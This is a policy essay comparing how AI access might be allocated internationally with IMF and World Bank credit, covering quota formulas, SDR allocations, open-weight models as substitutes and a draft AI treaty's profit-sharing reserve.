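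A separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, came at the end of September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as continued self-regulation, built around independent audits and internal controls. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These commitments mainly concern how companies control their own models and do not settle how the government chooses who may use them.

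### Credit and access compared

| | IMF or World Bank credit | AI access over a network |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Governments short of foreign currency or cheap finance for development | Potentially every country, including rich ones |
| Speed of withdrawal | Usually at the next review, three or six months later | Within hours |
| Monitoring | Staff periodically check budgets, laws and accounts | The operator can screen every request |
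| Storage | Foreign currency reserves | Finished work can be kept, future use cannot |
| Alternatives | Bond markets, other governments and regional funds, often scarce in a crisis | Rival developers and open-weight models |

The IMF can set conditions only for countries that borrow from it, whereas a body that allocated AI access would have customers in Germany and Canada as well as in Pakistan. Its influence would also last longer, because a government's need for the IMF usually fades after a crisis, while an economy that ran on AI would need access every day.

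In 2026, however, the need for any one model was much weaker than the need for dollars in a currency crisis. A government that has run out of foreign currency cannot pay for imported fuel or medicine, but most people who lost Fable 5 could go back to the model they had used the week before. The loss still hurt some users. HSF Kramer describes a lawsuit in which Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, alleges that the directive significantly damaged its business.

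A sudden cut-off does more harm because the customer has no time to arrange a substitute. In the formula, o may be close to zero on the first evening and rise over the following weeks as firms rewrite their software for another supplier. The IMF acts far more slowly than an AI supplier can.

The June order was also clumsy because it affected Americans whom the government did not want to exclude. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. If it collects this information, it could carry out a similar order against one nationality without cutting off other users. Developers can already block whole countries by location.

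Cutting off AI costs the supplier more than withholding a loan costs the lender. The IMF keeps its money when it stops payments, and other lenders often get scared and hold back too. An AI company that stops selling loses revenue, and its competitors gain customers. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A threat to cut off AI is therefore most credible if the supplier has no competitors, or if the same authority controls them all.

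The AI supplier has a clearer advantage in monitoring. Anthropic runs smaller AI systems that screen requests to Fable 5 and block those that look dangerous, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. After the June dispute it added a screen that stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though the screen also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The use of a loan is much harder to trace, because a government that borrows for a clinic can then spend the money it saved on the army. A body that wanted to keep its models out of state banks could find many violations in its own records.

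Those records would be of little help in enforcing ordinary economic policy, because they would not show whether a parliament had cut pensions or a minister had sold the railway at a fair price. An allocating body would need economists to check such things by reading budgets and visiting finance ministries, as the IMF does.

Governments can reduce their need for credit in a crisis by holding foreign currency, though this costs money. After the Asian crisis of 1997–98, several Asian governments built up very large reserves, partly so that they would never have to ask the IMF for help again. A country can't stockpile future use of a model that runs on someone else's server, but it keeps the work the model has already done. If a hospital used AI to write its scheduling program, it still has the program after a cut-off, but if it relies on the model to diagnose every scan, the diagnoses stop.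 A country can also store a model itself if the developer has published its parameters. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers lose control of parameters once they publish them.

### What access has bought so far

The June directive is weak evidence about leverage over governments, because its demands fell on Anthropic rather than on them. No foreign government could have ended the ban by changing its taxes or foreign policy. Anthropic negotiated and did not sue. By the time the government lifted the ban, the company had built the new screen. It had also committed to giving officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, setting aside computing power for government testing, and showing officials its threat reports before publication. Some of this continued existing cooperation, but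 the arrangement still resembles the IMF's prior actions, with a company in the borrower's place.

Allied governments talked about needing the United States less. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, who blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was never a good idea to have only one option. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said Europe wanted to avoid risky dependence on a single company or country. But the EU had launched its plan for more data centres and chip factories in early June, before the cut-off, so the directive cannot have caused it. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at a G7 summit in June, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive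 and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

A White House spokesman answered that the administration was balancing innovation against security concerns that affected allies too. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make Washington reconsider. Allies had good reason to look for alternatives, but the United States could reasonably expect that finding them would take years.

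Chips provide better evidence that access can buy something. A White House order of July 2025 created a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, with the stated aim of reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries. That is a policy of selling more, and it does not by itself show that buyers had to change anything. Individual deals went further:

- In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it was planning at home. The White House's fact sheet also recorded an Emirati commitment to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of American technology.
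- In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.
- Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips in July 2025, while Washington was considering tighter limits on sales to Malaysia itself.
- In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell a powerful older chip, the H200, to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds.

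These terms cover investment, security and a payment to the seller's government. Some of the investment would probably have happened anyway, since MGX, an Emirati fund, had joined the Stargate data centre project in the United States in January 2025, four months before the agreement. The security terms are easier to connect to the chips because they mostly govern where the chips go and who can use them.

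There is little evidence that AI access has changed economic policy more widely. There is no well-documented case of a government cutting pensions, selling a state company or rewriting its labour law to obtain a model or a chip. Such cases have accumulated over several decades of IMF lending, and many of the borrowers could not borrow elsewhere. Chip sellers have had only two years, and their best customers were rich states that were negotiating over many other things at the same time.

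### What Chinese loans did to World Bank conditions

If alternatives weaken a supplier's leverage, borrowers with another lender should get easier terms. *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Diego Hernandez, 2017) tests this with data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. It compares the number of conditions on World Bank loans with the aid each country received from China and other donors, allowing for other differences between borrowers. Countries that received Chinese finance had significantly fewer conditions.

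Other researchers usually quote the result as about 15% fewer conditions for every 1% increase in Chinese aid. That rate cannot hold for large changes, because doubling aid takes roughly seventy successive increases of 1%, and seventy successive cuts of 15% would leave practically no conditions. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, but it could also be wrong because China did not choose its borrowers at random. It may have favoured countries with oil or minerals, which the World Bank may have given fewer conditions for other reasons. China also publishes little about its lending to individual countries, so researchers have to piece the amounts together. Finally, counting conditions doesn't distinguish between dropping harsh ones and dropping trivial ones.

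It is still plausible that rival lenders weaken the World Bank's leverage, because the Bank exists to lend and a finance minister with another offer can turn it down. Angola is the usual example. In 2004, after years of inconclusive talks with the IMF about its public accounts, it took a $2 billion oil-backed loan from a Chinese state bank. The loan let Angola refuse the IMF's terms for five years, but it still needed the IMF in a severe crisis and borrowed from it in 2009, after the oil price collapsed.

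Loans from a rival lender also come with conditions. In *How China Lends* (2021), Anna Gelpern and colleagues read 100 Chinese loan contracts with governments and found unusually broad confidentiality clauses, along with clauses that might let the lender influence a borrower's domestic and foreign policies, for instance by cancelling the loan or demanding early repayment. The supply of such loans was also unreliable. Chinese lending to African governments fell by more than 90% between its peak in 2016 and 2022, which weakened borrowers' bargaining position through no fault of their own.

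### Open-weight models as the second supplier

Open-weight models could give AI customers an alternative, as Chinese loans did for African finance ministries. One advantage over a loan is that a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the supplier later decides. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Leicht expected them to be an attractive back-up for some purposes after the June cut-off, since a buyer can run them with relatively little risk. Singapore had already built its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei has been marketing the Chinese model DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI.

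How much protection open-weight models give depends on how far they are behind the best closed models. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that Chinese AI was about six months behind. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. By December the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro then led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

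*Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo, an American open-weight model, passed 65% of the tasks in a coding test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. If these scores are used as a crude measure of value, o would be about three-quarters of v, and Ergo cost only a tenth as much to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests, so a country without access to closed models could have done better than Ergo's score suggests. With substitutes this good, a cut-off in late 2026 would have been an expensive nuisance for most ordinary uses. It would have mattered more in cyber defence, where being a few months behind an attacker can be decisive. If AI research speeds up, a six-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability than it does now.

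Most governments cannot make the chips needed to run open-weight models. In October, the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding the model in memory takes a terabyte, or at least four of Nvidia's largest chips, and serving a whole country takes far more. Khawam argues that export controls can still limit open-weight models at the right chokepoints, and the supply of chips is an obvious candidate. But chips that have already arrived keep working, so a country can prepare for a cut-off by buying them in advance.

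Free models can also lead to a new dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach to the way Huawei sold telephone networks. The model is free, and the supplier sells the cloud services and equipment that go with it. A ministry could avoid some of this dependence by running a Chinese model on hardware from elsewhere, but it would still need engineers able to set that up.

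Supplying new models is as much a political decision as supplying loans. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

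The draft is mild compared with the American directive of June, and it would not affect models that other countries have already downloaded. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the proposal. But even simplified licensing would give Beijing a regular opportunity to refuse. Commercial decisions could also limit access. Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights.

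Chinese models may also owe part of their quality to American ones. US agencies accuse several Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an official who considered this the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing. Two people who knew the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If the official is right, an American supplier that restricted access to its models more tightly would also slow the competitors that limit its power.

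### What a ban on rival development would change

Lenders did not need the World Bank's permission to lend to Angola. But under Forethought's draft AI treaty, a non-member that trained a model above the permitted size without the body's consent would lose its good standing, and with it the right to buy AI access or take part in AI-related trade. The equivalent in finance would be a rule barring any country that set up its own development bank from borrowing from the IMF or buying anything paid for with an IMF loan.

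The draft's starting limit is high enough to leave room for strong competitors, but the body could lower it. Outsiders could then keep using the open-weight models they had already downloaded, but would get no new ones of frontier quality without the body's consent. The value of o would stay the same while v rose with each model the body released. A six-month lag would grow to two years, then five. The ban on AI-related trade could also stop a country in bad standing from replacing the chips that ran its old models.

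Membership could remove competitors as effectively as a ban. The draft would invite China to join. If the Chinese government owned shares in the body, it would earn money from the body's sales and have less reason to let Chinese companies give away a rival product. France, where Mistral is based, is not a founder, so French companies would need the consent of a body in which France had no vote unless it bought one.

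Forethought wants the limit because an uncontrolled project might build something dangerous. Open-weight models add to that worry because nobody can recall one that turns out to help terrorists. But this also means that nobody can cut off a customer who uses one. A hospital that lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have moved to another company's model over the weekend. Ten years into a strict ban, its only options would be the body's current model or whatever its government had downloaded a decade earlier.

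## Can a formula decide who gets what without a political choice?

A country that could get advanced AI from only one supplier would want to know its share in advance. One way to arrange this is to put a formula in the founding treaty that ties each country's share to population, income or some other statistic, so that the allocating body only has to calculate the result. The IMF has long used such formulas, and the economist who wrote its first one later described how he arrived at it.

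### The first IMF quotas

In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, the chief international economist at the US Treasury, asked his colleague Raymond Mikesell for a formula to set the quotas of the planned IMF. It had to use each country's gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade. White left the weights to Mikesell but told him roughly what quotas the formula should produce. Out of a total of about $10 billion, the United States should get about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half of that, the Soviet Union just under the British figure and China somewhat less. These were the four main wartime allies, and President Roosevelt and his secretary of state had already agreed on their order. Mikesell admitted in a memoir, quoted by Buira, to "a certain amount of freedom" in making the estimates fit.

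The resulting formula was

quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

where Y is national income, R is gold and dollar reserves, M is average imports, V is the largest swing in exports and X is average exports. White had set four targets, and the brackets contain four weights. Four adjustable numbers are generally enough to hit four targets exactly, although some of them may have to be negative. A close match with White's figures would therefore say very little about whether the formula measured anything useful.

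When the quota committee at Bretton Woods asked Mikesell to explain his estimates, he talked for twenty minutes about the factors involved without revealing the formula. He thought the delegates understood that "the process was more political than scientific". After more bargaining, the United States got a quota of $2.75 billion, Britain $1.3 billion, the Soviet Union (which never joined the IMF) $1.2 billion and China $550 million.

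IMF staff later accepted much of this account. *Alternative Quota Formulas* (2001) acknowledges that the choice of variables and weights reflected "preconceived notions" about the size of the IMF and its members, and that negotiators then adjusted the results for non-economic reasons. But White had given Mikesell no targets for the other forty or so countries, such as Peru and Norway, so their opening figures came from the formula and nobody had chosen them individually.

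### Today's formula

An IMF member's quota sets its contribution, most of its votes, its borrowing limit and its share of any new reserve assets the IMF creates. These functions conflict, because the countries most able to contribute are seldom the ones most likely to need a loan.

In the early 1960s the IMF added four formulas that favoured small exporters of raw materials. A country's calculated quota was the larger of the original formula's result and the average of the two lowest results from the new ones. The calculations had only a modest effect on actual quotas. In the review of 1997–99, members agreed to raise total quotas by 45% but distributed three-quarters of the increase in proportion to existing quotas. They therefore used the formulas to allocate less than 8% of the resulting total. Members also struck deals outside the formulas. Buira points out that Germany and Japan once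 received equal quotas although Japan's economy was twice as large, and that China's quota was later set equal to Canada's to the last decimal place.

In 2000 a panel of eight outside experts, led by the Harvard economist Richard Cooper, proposed a single formula with two variables, GDP and the variability of a country's foreign receipts and long-term capital flows. IMF staff then tested several alternatives. They started by choosing weights that reproduced the actual quotas of broad groups of countries, which they called a "neutral assumption". Mikesell had chosen his weights the same way, but to match White's targets rather than existing quotas.

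Members finally agreed on a new formula in 2008, and it is still in use. IMF's *2019 Quota Data Update* (2021) gives it as

share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's percentage of the world total. Openness adds up payments to and from other countries, variability measures swings in foreign receipts and capital flows, and reserves are official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets. The exponent slightly narrows the gap between large and small members, so a country whose weighted total is a thousand times another's gets a share about 700 times as large. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the United States, the sum in brackets was 16.3% on data up to 2017, and the exponent and rescaling reduced it to 14.9%.

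GDP is itself a mixture, weighted 60% to output at market exchange rates and 40% to output at purchasing power parity (PPP), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. The table shows how much the choice of variable matters. Figures are percentages of the world total. The 70 poorest countries are those eligible for the IMF's cheapest loans.

| | GDP, market rates | GDP, PPP | Openness | Reserves | Share under the formula | Actual quota share |
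|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 | 1.2 | 14.9 | 17.4 |
| China | 15.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 28.9 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| India | 3.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Netherlands | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Nigeria | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 70 poorest countries | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The United States has a larger economy than China at market exchange rates but a smaller one at PPP. Both measures are standard, and economists use them for different purposes. The Netherlands' share of world openness is more than three times its share of world GDP at market rates. The 2001 staff paper recommended dropping reserves, on the grounds that they were no longer a good indicator of how much a country could contribute or might need to borrow. The 2008 formula kept reserves at a 5% weight, which gave China about 1.4 points before the final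 adjustments.

Members have not let the formula alone set their quotas. In *A Challenging Imperative*, Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques calculate that applying it strictly would cut the American share of the vote to 13.99%, and the United States would lose its veto. China's share would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%, while the shares of many of the poorest countries would fall. The paper calls this politically unfeasible and recommends a simpler formula, with separate compensation for the poorest countries.

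In December 2023 IMF members agreed to raise every quota by 50%. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) notes that this departed from the quota formula. A uniform increase is also a formula, but it preserves the shares set by earlier bargains. It protected the American veto and the poorest members, whose share of quotas is larger than the 2008 formula would give them. The increase still needed approval from the US Congress in spring 2026, and in May the IMF extended the deadline for members' consent to 15 November, according to its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

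IMF members have meanwhile agreed to work on another formula. In April, the IMF (2026) published principles that repeat four tests adopted in 2008. A formula should be simple and transparent, suit the roles of quotas, be workable with good statistics and "produce results that are broadly acceptable to the membership". The last test lets governments consider a formula's results before they accept it.

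### Dividing $650 billion

In August 2021, during the pandemic, the IMF created $650 billion worth of special drawing rights (SDRs). These are reserve assets that the IMF credits to its members, which can exchange them with one another for dollars, euros and other major currencies. A country that spends its SDRs pays interest on them but does not have to negotiate an IMF programme. The IMF distributed the SDRs to members in proportion to their quotas (IMF 2021).

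| | SDRs received | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | $375 billion | 58% |
| Emerging and developing countries | $275 billion | 42% |
| of which low-income countries | $21 billion | 3% |
| United States | $113.3 billion | 17.4% |
| Africa | $33.7 billion | 5.2% |

These figures come from ECDPM (2022), a European think tank on development policy. The United States received more than five times as much as all low-income countries combined. The Atlantic Council calculated that Norway received about $950 per person and Switzerland $900, compared with $25 for the Philippines and $10 for Bangladesh.

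The division looks quite different when measured against the size of each economy. The National's *IMF says its 2021 allocation of $650bn in funds helped global economic* (2023) reports that the SDRs were worth as much as 6% of GDP in some low-income countries, a larger share than in richer ones. A finance minister in a small, poor country could reasonably welcome the money while resenting the formula.

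Quotas were a poor guide to need in a pandemic, because governments had designed them mainly around members' ability to finance the IMF and their likely need to borrow from it. But using them meant that nobody had to design a new rule during the emergency. Governments could correct the result only through voluntary transfers, and by January 2022 rich countries and China had pledged to pass on about $45 billion, or 7% of the total. The IMF's *2021 Special Drawing Rights Allocation* (2023) concludes that the allocation helped the world economy and lowered the risk premium that emerging and developing countries paid to borrow.

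### Scores that work like conditions

The International Development Association (IDA) is the World Bank's fund for poor countries. It divides much of its money by a formula that includes a score for the quality of each government's policies. In the version adopted in 2017, a country's share is proportional to

(performance rating)³ × population × (income per head)^−0.125

The performance rating is a weighted average of the quality of public administration (68%), economic, regulatory and social policies (24%), and the progress of the country's existing World Bank projects (8%). Bank staff rate the policies from 1 to 6 on sixteen criteria, including trade, debt, gender equality, property rights and corruption. Small countries get a minimum amount, and IDA has money outside the formula for crises, refugees and countries in conflict.

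Suppose a country scores 3 on everything and receives $300 million a year. The next table shows what it would gain by raising some of its scores to 3.5, if other countries' scores and the size of the fund stayed the same.

| What improves by half a point | New performance rating | Extra money a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trade policy only | 3.01 | $4 million |
| Control of corruption only | 3.07 | $21 million |
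| All eleven economic, regulatory and social criteria | 3.12 | $37 million |
| All five criteria for public administration | 3.34 | $114 million |

Under the formula, governments in effect earn extra money for reforming, without any official having to demand it. The amount differs by subject. A half-point improvement in the score for corruption earns five times as much as the same improvement in trade. A government that refuses to change loses only the extra money, whereas missing a binding IMF condition can stop a whole instalment.

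The rule still leaves much to staff judgement, since no statistic determines whether a civil service deserves a 3 or a 3.5. An allocating body could use a similar score for AI, rating each country's safeguards against misuse and tying its quota to the result. The body could then influence national policing and data centre security without negotiating conditions.

Scores can influence policy even when no money depends on them. *Doing Business*, an annual World Bank report that began in 2003, ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company. India's government aimed to reach the top 50, and the country climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Bank used to give countries higher scores for labour law if employers could dismiss workers more easily. In 2009, after trade unions and others objected, it stopped using those scores in its advice and its ratings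 for IDA, and it later removed them from the ranking.

In 2020 the World Bank found irregularities in its Doing Business data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded that China would have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, but that staff changed its data to raise it to 78th under pressure from the Bank's leaders, who were then seeking more capital from its members. Staff had also considered adding Hong Kong's figures to China's. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the leaders WilmerHale named, had since become head of the IMF. She denied wrongdoing, and the IMF's Board found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

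The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) also describes reported pressure by Chinese officials for a better rating in "a key World Bank publication". In the WilmerHale account, staff changed the formula's inputs and not the formula itself, so a treaty that fixed every weight would not prevent such changes.

### A tenth of the profits

Forethought's draft AI treaty has a simpler formula for the 10% reserve for countries in good standing. It divides half the reserve equally among those countries and half in proportion to their population. If the body made a profit of $10 trillion and paid out all of it, the reserve would receive $1 trillion, about five times what rich countries spent on official aid in 2024. If 190 countries with 8 billion people all qualified, each country would get $2.63 billion plus $62.50 per inhabitant.

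A country of 200 million people receives $15.1 billion, or $76 per person, while a country of 100,000 receives $2.64 billion, or $26,400 per person. Other rules would produce very different results. In the table, the large poor country has Nigeria's share of world GDP at market rates (0.6%), the large middle-income country has Brazil's (2.5%), and the island has a GDP of $1 billion in a world economy of $110 trillion.

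| Rule for dividing $1 trillion | Large poor country, 200 million people | Large middle-income country, 200 million people | Island, 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half by country, half by population | $15.1 billion ($76 a head) | $15.1 billion ($76) | $2.64 billion ($26,400) |
| Population only | $25 billion ($125) | $25 billion ($125) | $12.5 million ($125) |
| GDP only | $6 billion ($30) | $25 billion ($125) | $9 million ($91) |
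| Equal amount for each country | $5.3 billion ($26) | $5.3 billion ($26) | $5.3 billion ($52,600) |

Switching from the draft's rule to population alone would cut the island's payment by more than 99%. Any country with fewer than 42 million people, the average for the 190 countries, would get more under the draft than under a pure population rule. Roughly four-fifths of countries are smaller than that, but roughly four-fifths of the world's people live in larger ones. A vote by country would therefore probably keep the half shared equally among countries, while a vote by population would probably abolish it.

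Each rule has respectable arguments for it. Equal payments to every state reflect the legal equality of states and give small ones a meaningful sum. Population is the obvious basis if every person has an equal claim to the gains from AI. A GDP rule might compensate countries for the industries they stand to lose to automation, but it would pay the least per person in the poorest countries. It would also reinforce itself, because countries whose GDP had already grown from AI would receive larger payments.

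The equal half also makes it valuable to count as a country. The draft invites "economic areas" to become members and names China, the European Union and Chinese Taipei as examples. If the EU's 27 member states each received an equal payment, they would collect $71 billion together. If the EU counted as one country, it would get about $3 billion. Kosovo belongs to the IMF but not to the United Nations, so using the IMF's membership list instead of the UN's would bring it $2.6 billion a year. A large federation would also gain by splitting up if the allocating body recognised each part as a country.

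Excluding a country would slightly enrich the others. If a country of 200 million people lost its good standing and the body divided its payment among the rest, a country of 340 million, about the population of the United States, would gain around $560 million. This assumes the founders share in the reserve, which the draft appears to allow but does not settle. The gain is small compared with the American income from 52% of the equity, but some of the governments voting on a country's standing would profit from finding against it.

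### Goal, variables, weights and revision

Every allocation formula contains at least four choices that arithmetic cannot make: its goal, its variables, their weights and who may revise it.

Choosing a formula requires first choosing a goal, because people who want different things from AI would need different formulas. A formula meant to raise world output would favour countries with plenty of engineers, electricity and data centres. One meant to reduce poverty would favour countries that have few of these, and one meant to prevent misuse would favour countries whose data centres are most secure. Statistics can show how well each formula would serve its goal, but not which goal should come first. Combining several goals in one number, as IMF quotas do, makes it hard to say what would count as success.

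A formula's variables can look more objective than they are. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, based its members' first votes on their telephone traffic, which is a sensible measure because it shows roughly how much each country will use the system. But Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the count included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres as well as international ones. This added American traffic with places such as Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, and helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. Few other founding members had territory spread that far apart.

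An AI body that based shares on use would face many decisions of this sort. It could measure use by requests, tokens, computing time or money spent. If a French company sent a request from an office in Kenya to a data centre in Finland, the body could count it as use by any of the three countries. Negotiators could defend each choice on technical grounds, and they would know which one suited them.

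A formula's weights set the priority among its aims. IDA's formula takes both poverty and performance into account, but the exponents make performance far more important. A country half as rich as an equally rated neighbour gets 9% more per head, about what it would gain by raising its performance rating from 3.0 to 3.09. Before 2014 the exponent on performance was 5, so a country with a rating of 3.5 received 2.2 times as much per head as an equally poor one with a rating of 3. The donors and borrowing countries that negotiate IDA's funding cut the exponent to 4 and then to 3, partly to send more money to fragile states, though no new discovery about aid required the number 3. The cuts lowered the ratio to 1.6.

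The power to revise a formula can matter more than its contents. Any change in IMF quotas needs 85% of the vote, and no member's quota can change without its consent (IMF, 2023). The United States, with more than 15% of the vote, can therefore block any redistribution, and any other country can refuse a cut in its own quota. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's share of world GDP rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, while its share of IMF votes changed far less. It adds that many people see China's dissatisfaction as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes.

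Leaving a rule alone can also change its effect. Each IMF member originally received 250 basic votes on top of its quota-based votes, which gave small countries some protection. Quotas grew 37-fold, but basic votes stayed at 250 per member. Buira calculated that basic votes fell from 12.4% of the total to 2.1%, even though membership had roughly quadrupled. A reform that took effect in 2011 fixed their share at about 5.5%. The equal half of Forethought's reserve is a percentage from the start, so growth in profits would not erode it.

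Under the draft treaty, amendments need two-thirds of the votes, and the nine founders own 67% of the equity. If they all agreed, they could amend the treaty to cut the 10% reserve to 1%, even if every other country voted against it. The IMF's rule has the opposite fault, because it protects existing shares so well that they become outdated. An economy transformed by AI could make that happen much sooner.

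### What a formula can still prevent

These formulas are still useful, even though politics has shaped all of them. Without a formula, somebody usually has to decide each country's share individually, and there is good evidence that this kind of discretion can lead to favoritism. Countries on the UN Security Council had about 30% fewer conditions on their IMF loans, according to Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland. Nobody could reward them in the same way when the IMF issued SDRs in 2021, because existing quotas had already settled each country's percentage.

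Republican members of the US Congress complained that the 2021 issue would benefit China, Russia and Iran. All three did benefit, with Russia receiving about $18 billion and Iran about $5 billion. Under the formula, the United States could not withhold Russia's and Iran's shares while its allies received theirs. It could only support or oppose the whole issue. It had opposed one in 2020 under President Trump, but supported the 2021 issue under President Biden. The formula fixed each country's percentage but left the total to a vote that the United States could veto. Forethought's draft similarly leaves open how much profit to pay out.

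Politics also affected which countries could use their allocations. Afghanistan and Venezuela could not use their new SDRs in 2021 because IMF members disagreed about who governed them. A formula for allocating AI would need a rule for such cases, or a coup could cut off a country's hospitals from AI while other governments debated whom to recognise.

A published formula also makes favouritism easier to see. The IMF calculated that China's quota was 7 percentage points below what the formula would give it, a gap that made up more than half of all under-representation in the organisation. Critics can dispute the formula, but they can also use it to ask why a member has less than it prescribes. Without an agreed method, a government with a small share can only say that it deserves more. The *Doing Business* affair also supports publishing the method and data. Investigators could recalculate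 China's position and show the effect of each change, which would have been much harder if the rankings had simply been a committee's opinion.

Predictable shares also help recipients plan. A health ministry that knows it will receive a fixed percentage of the available computing power for ten years can train staff and redesign hospitals around it with less risk than a ministry whose access comes up for a vote every year. The total may still shrink, but the ministry can plan on the assumption that a foreign policy disagreement will not reduce its share.

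A formula chosen for political reasons can still restrain politicians later. The United States divides the seats in its House of Representatives among the states by population, but the shares never come out as whole numbers, so Congress needs a rule for rounding. After the 1920 census, Congress could not agree on a new division, and the old one stayed in force for another decade while cities grew. In 1941 it had to choose between two respectable methods whose results differed by one seat, which would go either to Arkansas, which was safely Democratic, or to Michigan, which leaned Republican. The Democratic majority chose the method that favoured Arkansas.

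The same method has applied after every census since, whichever party was in power, and states have lost seats without any vote in Congress on the new numbers. The partisan choice of 1941 restrained later politicians because the formula's results update automatically and are final, whereas the IMF's formula only produces a figure for governments to negotiate over. The population half of the AI reserve could be allocated the way House seats are, if the treaty specified whose population figures to use and gave members no vote on the result.

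## Which allocation decisions can be left to experts?

A treaty can set each country's share of AI, but somebody still has to find out how much AI is available and decide what happens when customers want more. Much of this looks like work for engineers, statisticians and accountants. If it is, an allocating body could leave it to professional staff and have its members vote only on a few large questions.

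A decision is technical if everyone affected agrees on the goal, evidence can show which option serves it better, and no group has to lose for another to gain. Choosing a cooling system for a data centre usually qualifies. Everyone wants the chips kept cool, engineers can measure which system uses less electricity, and the saving leaves no customer worse off.

Many decisions need expertise but aren't purely technical. Suppose two patients need a donated kidney and only one can have it. It would give a 30-year-old twenty more years of life and a 60-year-old, who has waited much longer, eight. Only doctors can make these estimates, but the estimates don't show whether extra years should count for more than time spent waiting.

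People lose only relative to some starting point, so a decision may become technical once a rule has settled who gets what. If quotas follow population, a census that lowers a country's figure also lowers its quota. The members, not the statisticians, chose whom to favour when they adopted the rule. Staff have to make such choices themselves in cases the rule does not cover.

### Shipping, coal and letters

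The British scholar David Mitrany had great hopes for experts working across borders. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he proposed a separate international agency for each task, covering whatever area the task required, perhaps a continent for railways and the whole world for aviation. Governments could run these services together without first settling their political differences. In *International functionalism and democracy*, Theiler (2022) points out that Mitrany made no provision for democracy in the agencies. Mitrany assumed that the nature of each task would determine the right policy, leaving little to argue about.

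*Experiments in international administration* traces part of this idea to Arthur Salter, a British official who worked with the Allied Maritime Transport Council in the First World War. German submarines had made ships scarce, and the Council helped Britain, France, Italy and the United States decide which cargoes to carry. It could not give orders, so officials from the national ministries compared their needs and persuaded their own governments to cut imports.

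The Council was a kind of allocating body, and it worked because its members wanted to win the same war. A French official who gave up shipping space for British wheat was still helping France. After the armistice, the United States refused to extend joint control of its resources into peacetime, and the system soon ended. Loading ships was still technical work, but the governments no longer shared a goal. Mitrany's approach is therefore most promising where countries already want the same thing, and weakest where they compete for a fixed supply.

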